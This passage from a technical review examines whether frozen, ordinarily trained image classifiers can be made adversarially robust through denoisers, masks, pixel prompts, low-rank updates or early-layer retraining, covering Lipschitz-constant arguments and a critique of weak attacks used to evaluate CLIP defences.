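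CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the per-value and L2 budgets are closer together. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.87, which a certificate at radius 1.0 covers. Carlini and colleagues certified 32.1% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius with the frozen ViT-B, so the smoothed classifier has at least about 32% robust accuracy at 4/255 per value. Robust accuracy for this network and budget is therefore not limited to around the 10% expected from guessing. The same argument at 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, well beyond those they report for CIFAR-10.

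### The size and cost of the denoiser

The diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used has 552 million parameters, compared with 305 million in the classifier it protects. That is about 117 times as many as a rank-32 LoRA update to a ViT-B, which has 4.72 million. The defence required no further training of the diffusion model, but it adds far more parameters to the network than any lightweight method does.

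The denoiser that Salman and colleagues used on ImageNet is much smaller. It is a DnCNN, a plain stack of convolutions 64 channels wide. Each 3×3 convolution between 64-channel layers has 36,864 weights, so at the usual depth of 17 to 20 layers the whole denoiser has under a million, fewer than the LoRA update. Parameter count therefore doesn't explain why a denoiser succeeds. The denoiser rewrites all 150,528 values of the image before the first frozen layer, whereas LoRA at rank 32 can change a layer's output in only 32 directions. Training the denoiser still took about 51 hours on four V100 GPUs.

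Smoothing also requires a lot of computation for each answer. Carlini and colleagues report that the denoiser and classifier together take 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. If that is the time for one noisy copy, a prediction from ten votes takes 15 seconds, and the 10,000 copies used for each ImageNet certificate take a little over four hours. Smaller networks are faster. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each, or nearly two minutes per image. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls this overhead prohibitive and argues that a probabilistic guarantee is unsuitable where security is critical.

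Using fewer copies shrinks the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree and the evaluator allows a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on p is 0.9993, so the radius at σ = 0.25 cannot exceed about 0.80, however good the classifier is. Larger radii need more copies or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. Without an attack, the smoothed BEiT's accuracy fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

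### Masks that switch frozen weights off

Another approach keeps every weight at its original value and chooses which weights to use. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) started with networks whose weights were random and never trained them. They gave each weight a score and ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, treating the others as zero. Then they attacked the training images with PGD and used the resulting errors to update the scores. This search solves the same min-max problem as adversarial training, but it trains the scores instead of the weights.

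On CIFAR-10, a fully adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 50.19% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. A randomly initialised ResNet-18, masked to keep 20% of its weights, came within 2.08 points of that. A wider network masked to keep 10% reached 51.39%. In Fu and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, the wider network masked to keep 5% beat the adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 2.51 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, a masked ResNet-101 had 26.68% robust accuracy, slightly above the 25.46% of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a similar number of active weights. A masked ResNet-50 reached only 21.99%.

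Random weights are a weak test of the claim about non-robust features, because ordinary training has not put any such features in them. Fu and colleagues also searched for masks in networks trained on clean images. Without masks, these networks had almost no robust accuracy, but the search still found subnetworks with decent robustness. These subnetworks were consistently less robust than those found in random networks, and the ones found in adversarially trained networks were the most robust. So clean pretraining left the frozen weights less suited to robustness than random weights, but did not make a robust subnetwork impossible to find.

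The mask should be counted as trained parameters, because setting a weight to zero changes the network's function just as editing the weight would. For a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights, the search adjusts one score per weight to decide whether to keep or drop it, so it trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning would. Storing the mask takes only one bit per weight, and Fu and colleagues put the overhead at about 3% of the model's size. A mask over a whole ViT-B would take about 86 million bits, while a rank-32 LoRA update at 32 bits per number takes about 151 million. The mask is smaller, but it can keep or drop each weight separately and has no rank limit.

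Being able to remove individual weights seems to matter. When Fu and colleagues allowed the search to remove only whole channels, they found no subnetwork with decent robustness. This fits the earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that robust and non-robust features overlap within units, although Fu and colleagues searched random networks.

### A single pattern added to every image

A pixel prompt is a fixed pattern that the defender adds to every image before the first layer. It acts in the same place as a denoiser but is far smaller, with at most 3,072 trainable numbers for a 32×32 colour image. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, trained one on attacked CIFAR-10 images in front of a frozen standard ResNet-18. The prompt raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 16.7%, the second figure measured with 100 PGD steps, but lowered accuracy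 on clean images from 94.92% to 27.75%.

A denoiser's correction depends on the image, but a prompt p is the same for every image. The attacker knows p, and the network receives x + p + δ, with the perturbation δ intact. In the worked example, adding constants to x₁ and x₂ shifts the feature a by the same amount for both classes, so the collision remains and robust accuracy stays at 50% or below. A deep network is not linear, so a prompt can move images to a region where the network's output is less sensitive to small changes. This may explain the gain to 16.7%.

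Chen and colleagues then trained one prompt for each class. At test time the defender tries all ten prompts on the image and picks the class that scores highest with its own prompt. Training the prompts separately gave 13.58% accuracy under the same attack, because each prompt also made the network more likely to assign images of other classes to its class. Training them jointly, with penalties for this effect, gave 33.63% and raised clean accuracy to 57.57%. Both versions have the same frozen weights and the same trainable parameters, so the lower score came from how the prompts were trained.

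Ten prompts have at most 30,720 trainable numbers, so a small correction can recover a good part of the lost robustness. Robustness is still well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives a ResNet-18 at this budget, and Chen and colleagues tested the prompts only with PGD. For comparison, they list three defences that do heavy computation on each test image, either before or inside the same kind of frozen network. One reached 50.6% at 59 times the normal inference time, another 40.3% at 176 times, and the third 0.4% at 518 times.

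## What do the Lipschitz constants of frozen layers prove?

A small Lipschitz constant can prove that a network is robust, but a large one in the frozen layers does not prove that the network can't become robust. Low-rank updates have an exact limit on how far they can reduce the Lipschitz constant of one frozen matrix. That limit concerns the most the matrix can stretch any input, and robust accuracy can be high or low whether the constant is above or below it.

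### The argument from magnification

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The argument for a ceiling on robustness is that ordinary training produces layers that magnify small changes, and that these changes grow from layer to layer until they are too large for a small trainable module to contain.

The whole-network version of this argument comes from a training method called Parseval networks. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives it as

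expected loss under attack ≤ expected clean loss + λΛε

where λ and Λ are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. Under lightweight adaptation, Λ includes the constants of the frozen layers, which training cannot reduce. Yuan and colleagues make a related claim about rank: a model that applies ordinary LoRA to standardly trained weights struggles to approximate the weights that full adversarial training would produce.

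The global Lipschitz constant L(f) is the smallest number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L(f) · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A local constant at x covers only inputs x′ within some radius of x, so it never exceeds the global one. For a linear layer Wx and Euclidean length, the global constant is easy to state. The matrix W stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors called its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. The largest, σ₁, is the layer's Lipschitz constant, also known as the spectral norm of W.

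When a function h follows a function g, g magnifies a change by at most L(g) and h magnifies the result by at most L(h). This gives the product bound:

L(h∘g) ≤ L(h) · L(g)

Common activations such as ReLU have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant of a plain feedforward network. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes training methods that penalise this product directly.

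A bound of this kind turns into a robustness certificate through the margin m, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the highest other score. Suppose that no score can change by more than L times the size of the perturbation. An attack of size ε then lowers the winning score by at most Lε and raises a rival by at most Lε, so the prediction cannot change while

ε < m / (2L)

If an input's margin is 4 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this guarantee that needs only a local constant. Local constants matter in practice because the attacker cannot perturb the input by more than the budget allows.

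Yang and colleagues also asked how steep a robust classifier has to be. They scored each class by an input's distance to that class, divided by r. If different classes lie at least 2r apart, this classifier has a local constant of 1/r and is perfectly robust to perturbations up to size r. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart, measured by the largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. That allows a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, with a constant of about 9.4. This measurement on existing images does not guarantee perfect accuracy on new ones, but the image data do not seem to require a steep function. A theorem called the law of robustness addresses the separate question of how many parameters a smooth function needs.

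### Why a large frozen constant sets no ceiling

A small Lipschitz constant L can certify robustness, but a large L only shrinks the radius within which robustness is guaranteed. Attacks may still fail outside that radius. Nern and colleagues call an input that fails their condition "ambiguous", and the word also fits here. There are three reasons why a large constant in the frozen layers doesn't prove fragility.

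**The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant.** The two frozen features of the worked example, a = x₁ + 20x₂ and b = x₁ − 20x₂, form a layer that stretches the x₂ direction by 28.3 and the x₁ direction by 1.41, so its constant is 28.3. The output layer a + b has a constant of 1.41, which gives a product bound of 40. The network actually computes 2x₁, whose constant is 2. Since the score is 2 or −2 and its sign decides the class, the product bound guarantees robustness only to perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.05, while the true constant guarantees it up to 1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.2 produces a perturbation no longer than 0.28, so the network withstands every such attack, but the product bound is too loose to prove it.

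The bound is loose because the next layer may not stretch the direction that one layer stretches most. ReLU layers loosen it further, since a unit that is off passes on no change. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, found that at most half the units in each layer of a small digit classifier were active on any test image. Leaving out units that stay off under small perturbations gave them bounds two to three times tighter than the global one.

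In deep networks, the bound can be far too loose to reflect measured behavior. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues, 2026) cites a language model with 145 million parameters that needed a Lipschitz constant of up to 10²⁶⁴ to match an unconstrained baseline. No two nonzero 32-bit floating-point numbers have a ratio that large.

**Rescaling changes the constant without changing any prediction.** Dividing a and b by 28.3 gives the frozen layer a constant of 1, and multiplying the output weights by 28.3 restores every score. Zhu, Zhang and Evans raised this objection to scale-dependent definitions of robust features, and it applies equally to Lipschitz constants. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses such a rescaling in a proof, dividing the output of an auto-encoder by a constant C to get a map with a Lipschitz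 constant of 1. The division is valid, but a later layer can multiply by C again.

Multiplying a network's final scores by 100 multiplies both its Lipschitz constant and its margin by 100, but leaves its decisions unchanged. Only the ratio of margin to constant can therefore be relevant to robustness.

**Later layers may ignore the directions that the frozen layers magnify.** For a linear output layer with weight rows W_y and W_j, an attack turns class y into class j only if

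(W_y − W_j) · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

is negative and larger in size than the margin between the two classes. The attack can move the features φ a long way without affecting this product, as happens with the x₂ part that a + b cancels. A spectral norm records the largest stretch in any direction and carries no information about which directions the output layer reads.

A small constant is also a poor diagnosis unless it is compared with the margin. Suppose the backbone keeps only the feature a and divides it by 100. Its constant is now 0.2, but its collisions remain, so no classifier on it can exceed 50% robust accuracy. Proving such a ceiling requires stronger evidence than the size of a constant, such as the collision argument.

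### What a rank-r update can do to one matrix

LoRA replaces a frozen matrix W with W + BA, where the update BA has rank at most r. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest spectral norm that any such update can reach:

min over BA of rank at most r of ‖W + BA‖ = σᵣ₊₁(W)

Subtracting the r strongest directions of W lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant to σᵣ₊₁, and no other update of rank r can lower it further. The r + 1 strongest input directions span a space of r + 1 dimensions, so an update of rank r must send some nonzero vector in that space to zero. The adapted matrix acts on that vector exactly as W does, and W stretches every vector in that space by a factor of at least σᵣ₊₁.

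For a frozen matrix with singular values 10, 8, 6 and 1, the limits are as follows.

| Rank of the update | Smallest possible spectral norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 |

A rank-2 update lowers the worst case by 40%, and a rank-3 update lowers it by 90%. The reduction depends entirely on where the singular values drop. If they decay slowly, a low-rank update barely helps. For a 768×768 matrix whose singular values start at 10 and each fall 1% below the one before, the smallest norm a rank-32 update can reach is 7.25. Halving the norm takes rank 69, and cutting it to a tenth takes rank 230. If all the singular values are equal, no update short of full rank lowers the norm.

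This limit on low-rank training is exact for a single matrix, but applying it to robust accuracy requires further assumptions, none of which is safe.

One assumption is that the layer receives inputs in its worst directions. The spectral norm covers every possible input vector, but a layer inside a network receives only what the layers before it produce. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) builds its theory on the related point that, once the backbone is frozen, the training loss depends on an adapted matrix only through the frozen activations that reach it. In adversarial training, those activations include attacked ones. If all the changes an attacker can cause at this layer lie in the direction of the singular value 10, a rank-1 update can cancel them completely, even though the spectral norm stays at 8. But the same direction may also carry information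 about the class.

*HiP-LoRA* (2026), a method designed for another purpose, penalises updates along the largest singular directions of the frozen matrix, and can penalise them more heavily along the stronger directions. The norm-minimising update removes these same directions, so making the layer smoother conflicts with preserving the pretrained model.

The worked example shows that robustness does not require a lower norm. Its feature matrix has singular values 28.3 and 1.41. A rank-1 update can remove the x₂ direction, which makes both features equal x₁ and lowers the norm to 1.41. But the unmodified matrix already supports 100% robust accuracy with the output layer a + b, so the two versions are equally robust even though their norms differ by a factor of 20.

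Other trainable parts can also compensate for this limit. A trainable layer after the matrix can cancel what the update did not remove, and an input filter can remove the perturbation before it reaches the matrix.

### Attention, residual connections and layer normalisation

Vision transformers complicate the argument further, because the product of spectral norms does not describe their computation. Their attention layers update each token (the vector for one image patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens.

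*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant under any of the usual vector norms. The proof uses a token equal to zero, which gives equal weight to all the others. A slight change to this token shifts the weights towards some of the others, and the farther apart they are, the more this shift moves their weighted average. The output's sensitivity to the change is proportional to their variance, which has no upper limit.

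The problem comes from multiplying tokens with each other before the softmax, the function that turns token similarities into weights, and from multiplying those weights by token values afterwards. The softmax itself is not the cause. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 across the same family of norms, and measurements in three vision transformers stayed below that value.

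Real tokens are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) accordingly calls the restriction to bounded inputs no significant limitation in practice. Attention then has a finite constant, and Odonnat and colleagues note that tight upper bounds on it exist. They also bound the average factor by which an attention layer magnifies the difference between two inputs. Their bound depends on the output matrix O, the value matrix V, and A, the scaled product of the query and key matrices that compute the token similarities. For a single attention head in which O, V and A each have spectral norm 1, it simplifies to

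√(3n + (12n + 3)r⁴)

for n tokens of length at most r. With the 197 tokens of a ViT-B and a length of 20, which is about the average in a ViT, the bound is roughly 19,500. It depends on r, so the weights alone do not determine how much a frozen attention layer can magnify. A trainable module earlier in the network can change it by changing the tokens.

Residual connections affect the argument in a different way. Each attention or feedforward step adds its output to its input, so it computes x + F(x). A perturbation δ therefore reaches the next step as

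δ + F(x + δ) − F(x)

Even if a trained correction makes F completely insensitive to its input, the perturbation δ still passes through at full length along the residual path. To cancel it, F must change by −δ, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. If the constant is c < 1, at least a fraction 1 − c of the perturbation's length survives. So a correction that only smooths F can stop a block from adding to the perturbation but cannot remove what earlier blocks let through.

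The residual path also inflates the product bound. Each step has a constant of at most 1 + L(F), and a ViT-B has 24 such steps. If every F has a constant of 1, the product is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If every F has a constant of 0.1, the product is still 9.8, although the steps might leave the perturbation almost unchanged.

Layer normalisation, which precedes each attention and feedforward step in a ViT, subtracts a token's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division shrinks a small perturbation roughly tenfold if the standard deviation is 10 and enlarges it roughly tenfold if the standard deviation is 0.1. Scaling the whole token by a positive constant doesn't change the normalised result, so uniformly reducing an earlier layer's output may have no effect on later layers. Normalisation also bounds the length of the tokens that attention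 receives. A standardised 768-dimensional token has a length of about 27.7 before the learned scale and shift.

Odonnat and colleagues measured what these components do in pretrained vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters. They passed pairs of different images through the networks and divided the difference between each component's outputs by the difference between its inputs. On average, attention and feedforward layers enlarged the differences, and layer normalisation shrank them. These are averages over ordinary images, so an attacker could find larger ratios.

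They then fine-tuned one type of component at a time on 11 clean image datasets. Training the attention modules gave an average accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 89.8% for the normalisation layers before them. The components that magnify changes most were also the easiest to adapt, at least for clean accuracy. They link sensitivity to inputs with larger training gradients. If that also holds for adversarial training, a high Lipschitz constant in a frozen layer would be a reason to put trainable parameters there.

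### Measured constants in standard and robust networks

Measurements do show that ordinary training produces steeper networks. For each test image, Yang and colleagues used a PGD-like search within the perturbation budget for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. Because the search can miss the worst perturbation, the averages probably understate the local constants, whereas the product bound overstates them. The budget was 0.031 per pixel value (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes.

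| Training method | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 constant | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 425.7 | 7.89% | 32,228.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 21.32% | 28.5 | 62.14% | 886.8 |
| Adversarial training | 43.51% | 26.2 | 82.25% | 288.0 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 43.66% | 28.0 | 79.90% | 2,144.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.58% | 13.1 | 82.13% | 200.9 |

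The standard network's Lipschitz constant is 16 times that of the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and 112 times on Restricted ImageNet. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients, while TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, for output changes under attack.

Among the networks that had some protection, the Lipschitz constant predicts robust accuracy much less well. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, but TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has more than twice the constant of gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy is almost 18 points higher. The constants leave out the margins, which can be very different in two networks with the same constant.

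Later studies found the same pattern. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark of robust models, reports that networks of the same architecture are significantly less smooth after standard training than after robust training. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also found smaller Lipschitz constants after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, though, its method had a relatively large constant and the highest accuracy on the worst-case samples.

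*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed bounds on local Lipschitz constants. A network trained with a penalty on its input gradients had smaller bounds than a standard one and failed less often at every attack size tested, from 1/256 to 1/2 in Euclidean norm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two small networks with the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%. Their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the accuracy of the network with the smaller bound fell more gradually as the attack grew.

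All of these comparisons are between networks in which training could change every weight. They support the view that robust networks tend to be smooth, but none of them tested whether a trainable part could compensate for a steep, frozen backbone.

### Limiting the constant during fine-tuning

Ordinary LoRA doesn't limit the norm of its update, so the adapted layer can have a larger Lipschitz constant than the frozen layer alone. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that a perturbation reaching an attention layer passes through both the frozen matrix and the update, so a large update can magnify it further. The paper limits the growth of the LoRA matrices, and offers this limit as a proxy for stability, not a certificate. *CRMA* (2026) aims to keep language models stable through a series of fine-tuning tasks by building a spectral bound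 into the adapter.

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) offer the most precise control in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*. Their method, NB-LoRA, writes the update in a form that automatically keeps each of its singular values within a chosen limit, and they prove that this form can represent every matrix within those limits. They introduced it to make training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and to reduce forgetting of the original task.

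NB-LoRA limits the norm of BA, but the network's sensitivity depends on W + BA. If the update's spectral norm is at most δ, the adapted matrix's norm lies between σ₁ − δ and σ₁ + δ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of W. The limit therefore prevents the update from making the layer much steeper or much smoother. If W has singular values of 10, 8, 6 and 1, a rank-3 update can lower the norm to 1 at best, and doing so requires an update of norm at least 9. With δ = 1, the adapted norm stays at 9 or above, whatever the rank.

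*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses Lipschitz measurements in adversarial training with a small trainable part. The method repeatedly updates a vision-language model's prompts, and its analysis relies on each round shrinking differences between states. Measurements on clean images and on images attacked at 1/255 support this near the states the trained model reaches, but the paper says they are not a global certificate. The measured constant describes the prompt-updating loop, so it does not bound how far an attack can move the frozen backbone's features.

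## Which layers have to change?

In a network with only ordinary training, the change has to start in or before the early layers. Adversarially retraining only the early layers of a convolutional network makes it robust, but retraining only the late layers does not. Similar results exist for CLIP, a large image-text model, though the attacks used in those experiments look weak. Methods that update a few "critical" layers at other depths mostly start from networks that are already robust, so their success is poor evidence about a frozen standard backbone.

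### Retraining part of a convolutional network

Linear and two-layer classifiers on frozen standard features reached only 10–15% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which left open whether a much larger trainable part could do better. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) tested this in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They split VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each, at the points where the network reduces the image resolution, and trained each whole network on clean images. Then they chose a cut-off point, reset every module on one side of it to random weights, and retrained those modules on attacked images while keeping the other side frozen. They also ran the reverse experiment, starting with adversarial training and retraining the reset modules on only clean images.

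Siddiqui and Breuel trained on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10, using a seven-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, they tested only ResNet-50 and trained it with a one-step attack at 4/255. They evaluated with PGD, using 200 steps from a single starting point. They acknowledge that stronger attacks exist and ask readers to compare layers rather than rely on the absolute scores.

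On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the late modules did not make the networks robust, but adversarially retraining the early modules did. Conversely, retraining only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy.

Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the test on ResNet-18 one layer at a time. Robust accuracy rose as more early layers were retrained and flattened after the first seven. The first layer gave the largest single gain, and the rest accumulated gradually. In a standard ResNet-18, the first seven convolutions hold about 0.38 million of the network's 11.2 million weights, or 3.4%. So on CIFAR-10, retraining this small share of the weights was nearly as good as retraining all of them. They also tried every combination of modules on this network. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial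 modules were left out of adversarial training, and no mix of early and late modules did better.

This result is weaker on larger images. The later modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the third, fourth and fifth of the six modules also mattered a lot. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest this is because objects fill more of a large picture, so the network needs a wider view to recognise them, and because most of the parameters are in the later modules. The third to fifth modules hold about 91% of the weights in a standard ResNet-50, so an adaptation that has to change all three is no longer lightweight. The paper's conclusion that retraining only the early layers is "necessary and sufficient" therefore fits CIFAR-10 much better than ImageNet.

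"Necessary" is also too strong because a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier gives certified robustness without changing any early weights. Siddiqui and Breuel compare only ways of retraining the network's own layers, and within that comparison the early layers are the ones that matter.

The modules started from random weights, so these were not fine-tuning experiments. The early modules learned from scratch to produce signals that the frozen late layers, trained on ordinary features, could still use. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually runs for far fewer than the 300 epochs that Siddiqui and Breuel used on CIFAR-10, so its results could be better or worse.

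### Why the late layers failed

The size of the trainable part is an unlikely explanation, because the late modules of a ResNet-18 hold nearly all of its weights. A representation limit is possible, but nobody has shown one here. The first convolution of a standard ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image into 16,384, so its output has enough dimensions to preserve all the information in the image. The ReLU and pooling operations that follow may still map different images to the same features.

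*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* points out that the collision measure of Bhagoji and colleagues counts any early layers that keep different inputs apart as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo a bad choice of features. In these experiments, training the late modules did not undo it. Either the early features already contained collisions, or a correction was possible but training did not find it.

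Siddiqui and Breuel favour an explanation based on the network's features. They used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to project ResNet-50's feature vectors for clean and attacked images onto two dimensions. In the ordinarily trained network, the clean and attacked vectors already differed substantially after the first block, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. In the adversarially trained network, the two distributions matched closely. They conclude that attacked images produce features that later layers cannot classify consistently.

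The plots do not prove that conclusion. If attacked images land in a region of their own, a late layer trained on attacked images could learn to classify that region. It would fail only if attacked cats and attacked dogs landed in the same place within the region, which comparing all clean vectors with all attacked vectors does not test. The plots do explain why a layer trained only on clean images fails, since its training included no inputs from that region.

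Two other studies of convolutional networks also suggest that early layers matter more for robustness. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow adversarially trained only parts of networks and found that every layer contributes to robustness but that the earlier ones are more crucial. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) starts with an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet and reports that resetting its last layers and retraining them on clean images did not reduce robust accuracy under PGD-20. Retraining only the last two blocks raised it slightly, but robustness dropped suddenly as more blocks were retrained. A normally trained last layer therefore does not prevent robustness when the features below it are robust.

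### Swapping robust modules into CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, asked the same question about CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it can handle new classes without training on them. Nie and colleagues compared standard CLIP with versions that had undergone full adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255. The two most relevant here are TeCoA, which uses the class labels during fine-tuning, and FARE, which does not.

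One experiment replaced the modules of standard CLIP with those of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version, one after another from the input upwards, and measured robust accuracy after each swap. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, standard CLIP scored 0% at 4/255. Swapping in FARE's patch embedding raised this to 55.0%, and adding the attention layer of FARE's first block raised it to 80.7%. Later modules added little. The pattern was the same on four other datasets and with modules from TeCoA.

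The swap is in one respect a harder test than retraining, because CLIP's later layers could not adjust to their new inputs. The swapped parts are also small. In a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, the patch embedding has about 0.59 million weights, less than 1% of the network. But FARE's embedding came from a run that updated every layer, so although the swap shows that a good embedding exists, it doesn't show that training the embedding alone would find it.

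As more of the middle and deep layers came from the fine-tuned model, both clean and robust accuracy fell steadily on datasets of flowers, food and cars, which differ from the ImageNet images used for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that the deep layers combine visual details into meanings, and that adversarial fine-tuning ties these layers to the ImageNet classes.

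They found two changes in the early layers that could explain the robustness.

**The patch embedding becomes a low-pass filter.** The embedding is a convolution, so the Fourier transform of its weights shows how it affects each spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across a patch, and high frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. FARE's embedding amplifies low frequencies more than CLIP's does and suppresses many high ones, where Nie and colleagues find much of the adversarial noise.

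**After adversarial fine-tuning, the first attention layer gives nearly the same output for any image**, so it cannot magnify an attack. Nie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) between the layer's outputs for pairs of unrelated photographs. The average was 0.37 in standard CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. In FARE, the similarity was about 0.95 even between a plain white image and a photograph.

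To explain the second change, Nie and colleagues point to the attention maps, which concentrate on white background regions. They argue that small perturbations have a negligible relative effect on pixels near 255. This argument is doubtful, since a budget of 4/255 can lower a white pixel by four steps, just as it can a grey one. The layer's near-constant output is enough to explain the benefit, whatever the layer attends to.

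### Imitating the robust layers with all weights frozen

R-Adapt, the method that Nie and colleagues built on these observations, adds both effects to standard CLIP and changes none of its weights. First, it filters the image. The filter multiplies each spatial frequency by

exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the distance from zero frequency and D₀ is usually 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, this amounts to a blur with a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels. A wave with ten cycles across the image keeps 97% of its strength, one with 40 cycles keeps 61%, and the fastest horizontal wave, with 112 cycles, keeps 2%.

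Second, R-Adapt replaces the output h of the first attention layer with a mixture of h and a fixed array A, which Nie and colleagues call the robustness anchor:

ĥ = αA + βh

The anchor is the same for every image. It has one vector for each token, so in a ViT-B with 197 tokens it would have 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. It can come from three places:

- the response of standard CLIP's own first attention layer to a white image, with no training at all;
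- the response of a fine-tuned model such as FARE to the same white image;
- training on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, a version called R-Adapt⁺.

With an anchor from a fine-tuned model, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the method discards the real attention output. For R-Adapt⁺, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, so the method passes on a fifth of any change in h.

The anchor and the filter work better together than apart. On Caltech256 at 4/255, the anchor alone gave 44.2% robust accuracy, the filter alone 57.5%, and both together 82.5%. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the corresponding scores were 16.3%, 30.3% and 71.3%. The combination may work better because a constant attention output cannot remove the perturbation that travels along the residual path, but the filter shrinks that perturbation beforehand.

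Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ scored 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% under attack at 4/255, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE. These results deserve a close check because, if they hold, a fixed blur and a small array of trained parameters beat full adversarial fine-tuning on 1.28 million images, and frozen non-robust weights place almost no limit on performance in this setting.

### Doubts about the attacks on R-Adapt

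The 57.2% is labeled AutoAttack, but it is the score against only one of AutoAttack's four components, a version of PGD called APGD-CE. In a full evaluation, an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Nie and colleagues report the other three separately, along with ordinary PGD and C&W, which directly targets the gap between class scores. The table gives their averages over the 16 datasets.

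| Model | Clean | PGD 1/255 | PGD 4/255 | C&W 4/255 | APGD-CE 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 56.4% | 39.2% | 53.9% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 61.3% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 57.2% |

TeCoA's robust accuracy barely changes with the perturbation budget. Under PGD, quadrupling the budget to 4/255 lowers it by 0.3 points, leaving it within about a point of clean accuracy. Under C&W, it rises slightly, from 48.7% at 1/255 to 48.8% at 2/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 2/255. An attack that fails to use its budget is a more likely explanation for the flat curve than very large margins, because adversarially trained networks normally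 lose far more accuracy as the budget grows.

The other AutoAttack components raise the same suspicion. FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, left undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, although PGD had already reduced it to zero at 2/255. Because FAB could not break the undefended network, it is not a valid test of defended ones. Its scores for FARE and R-Adapt⁺ were also identical at both budgets.

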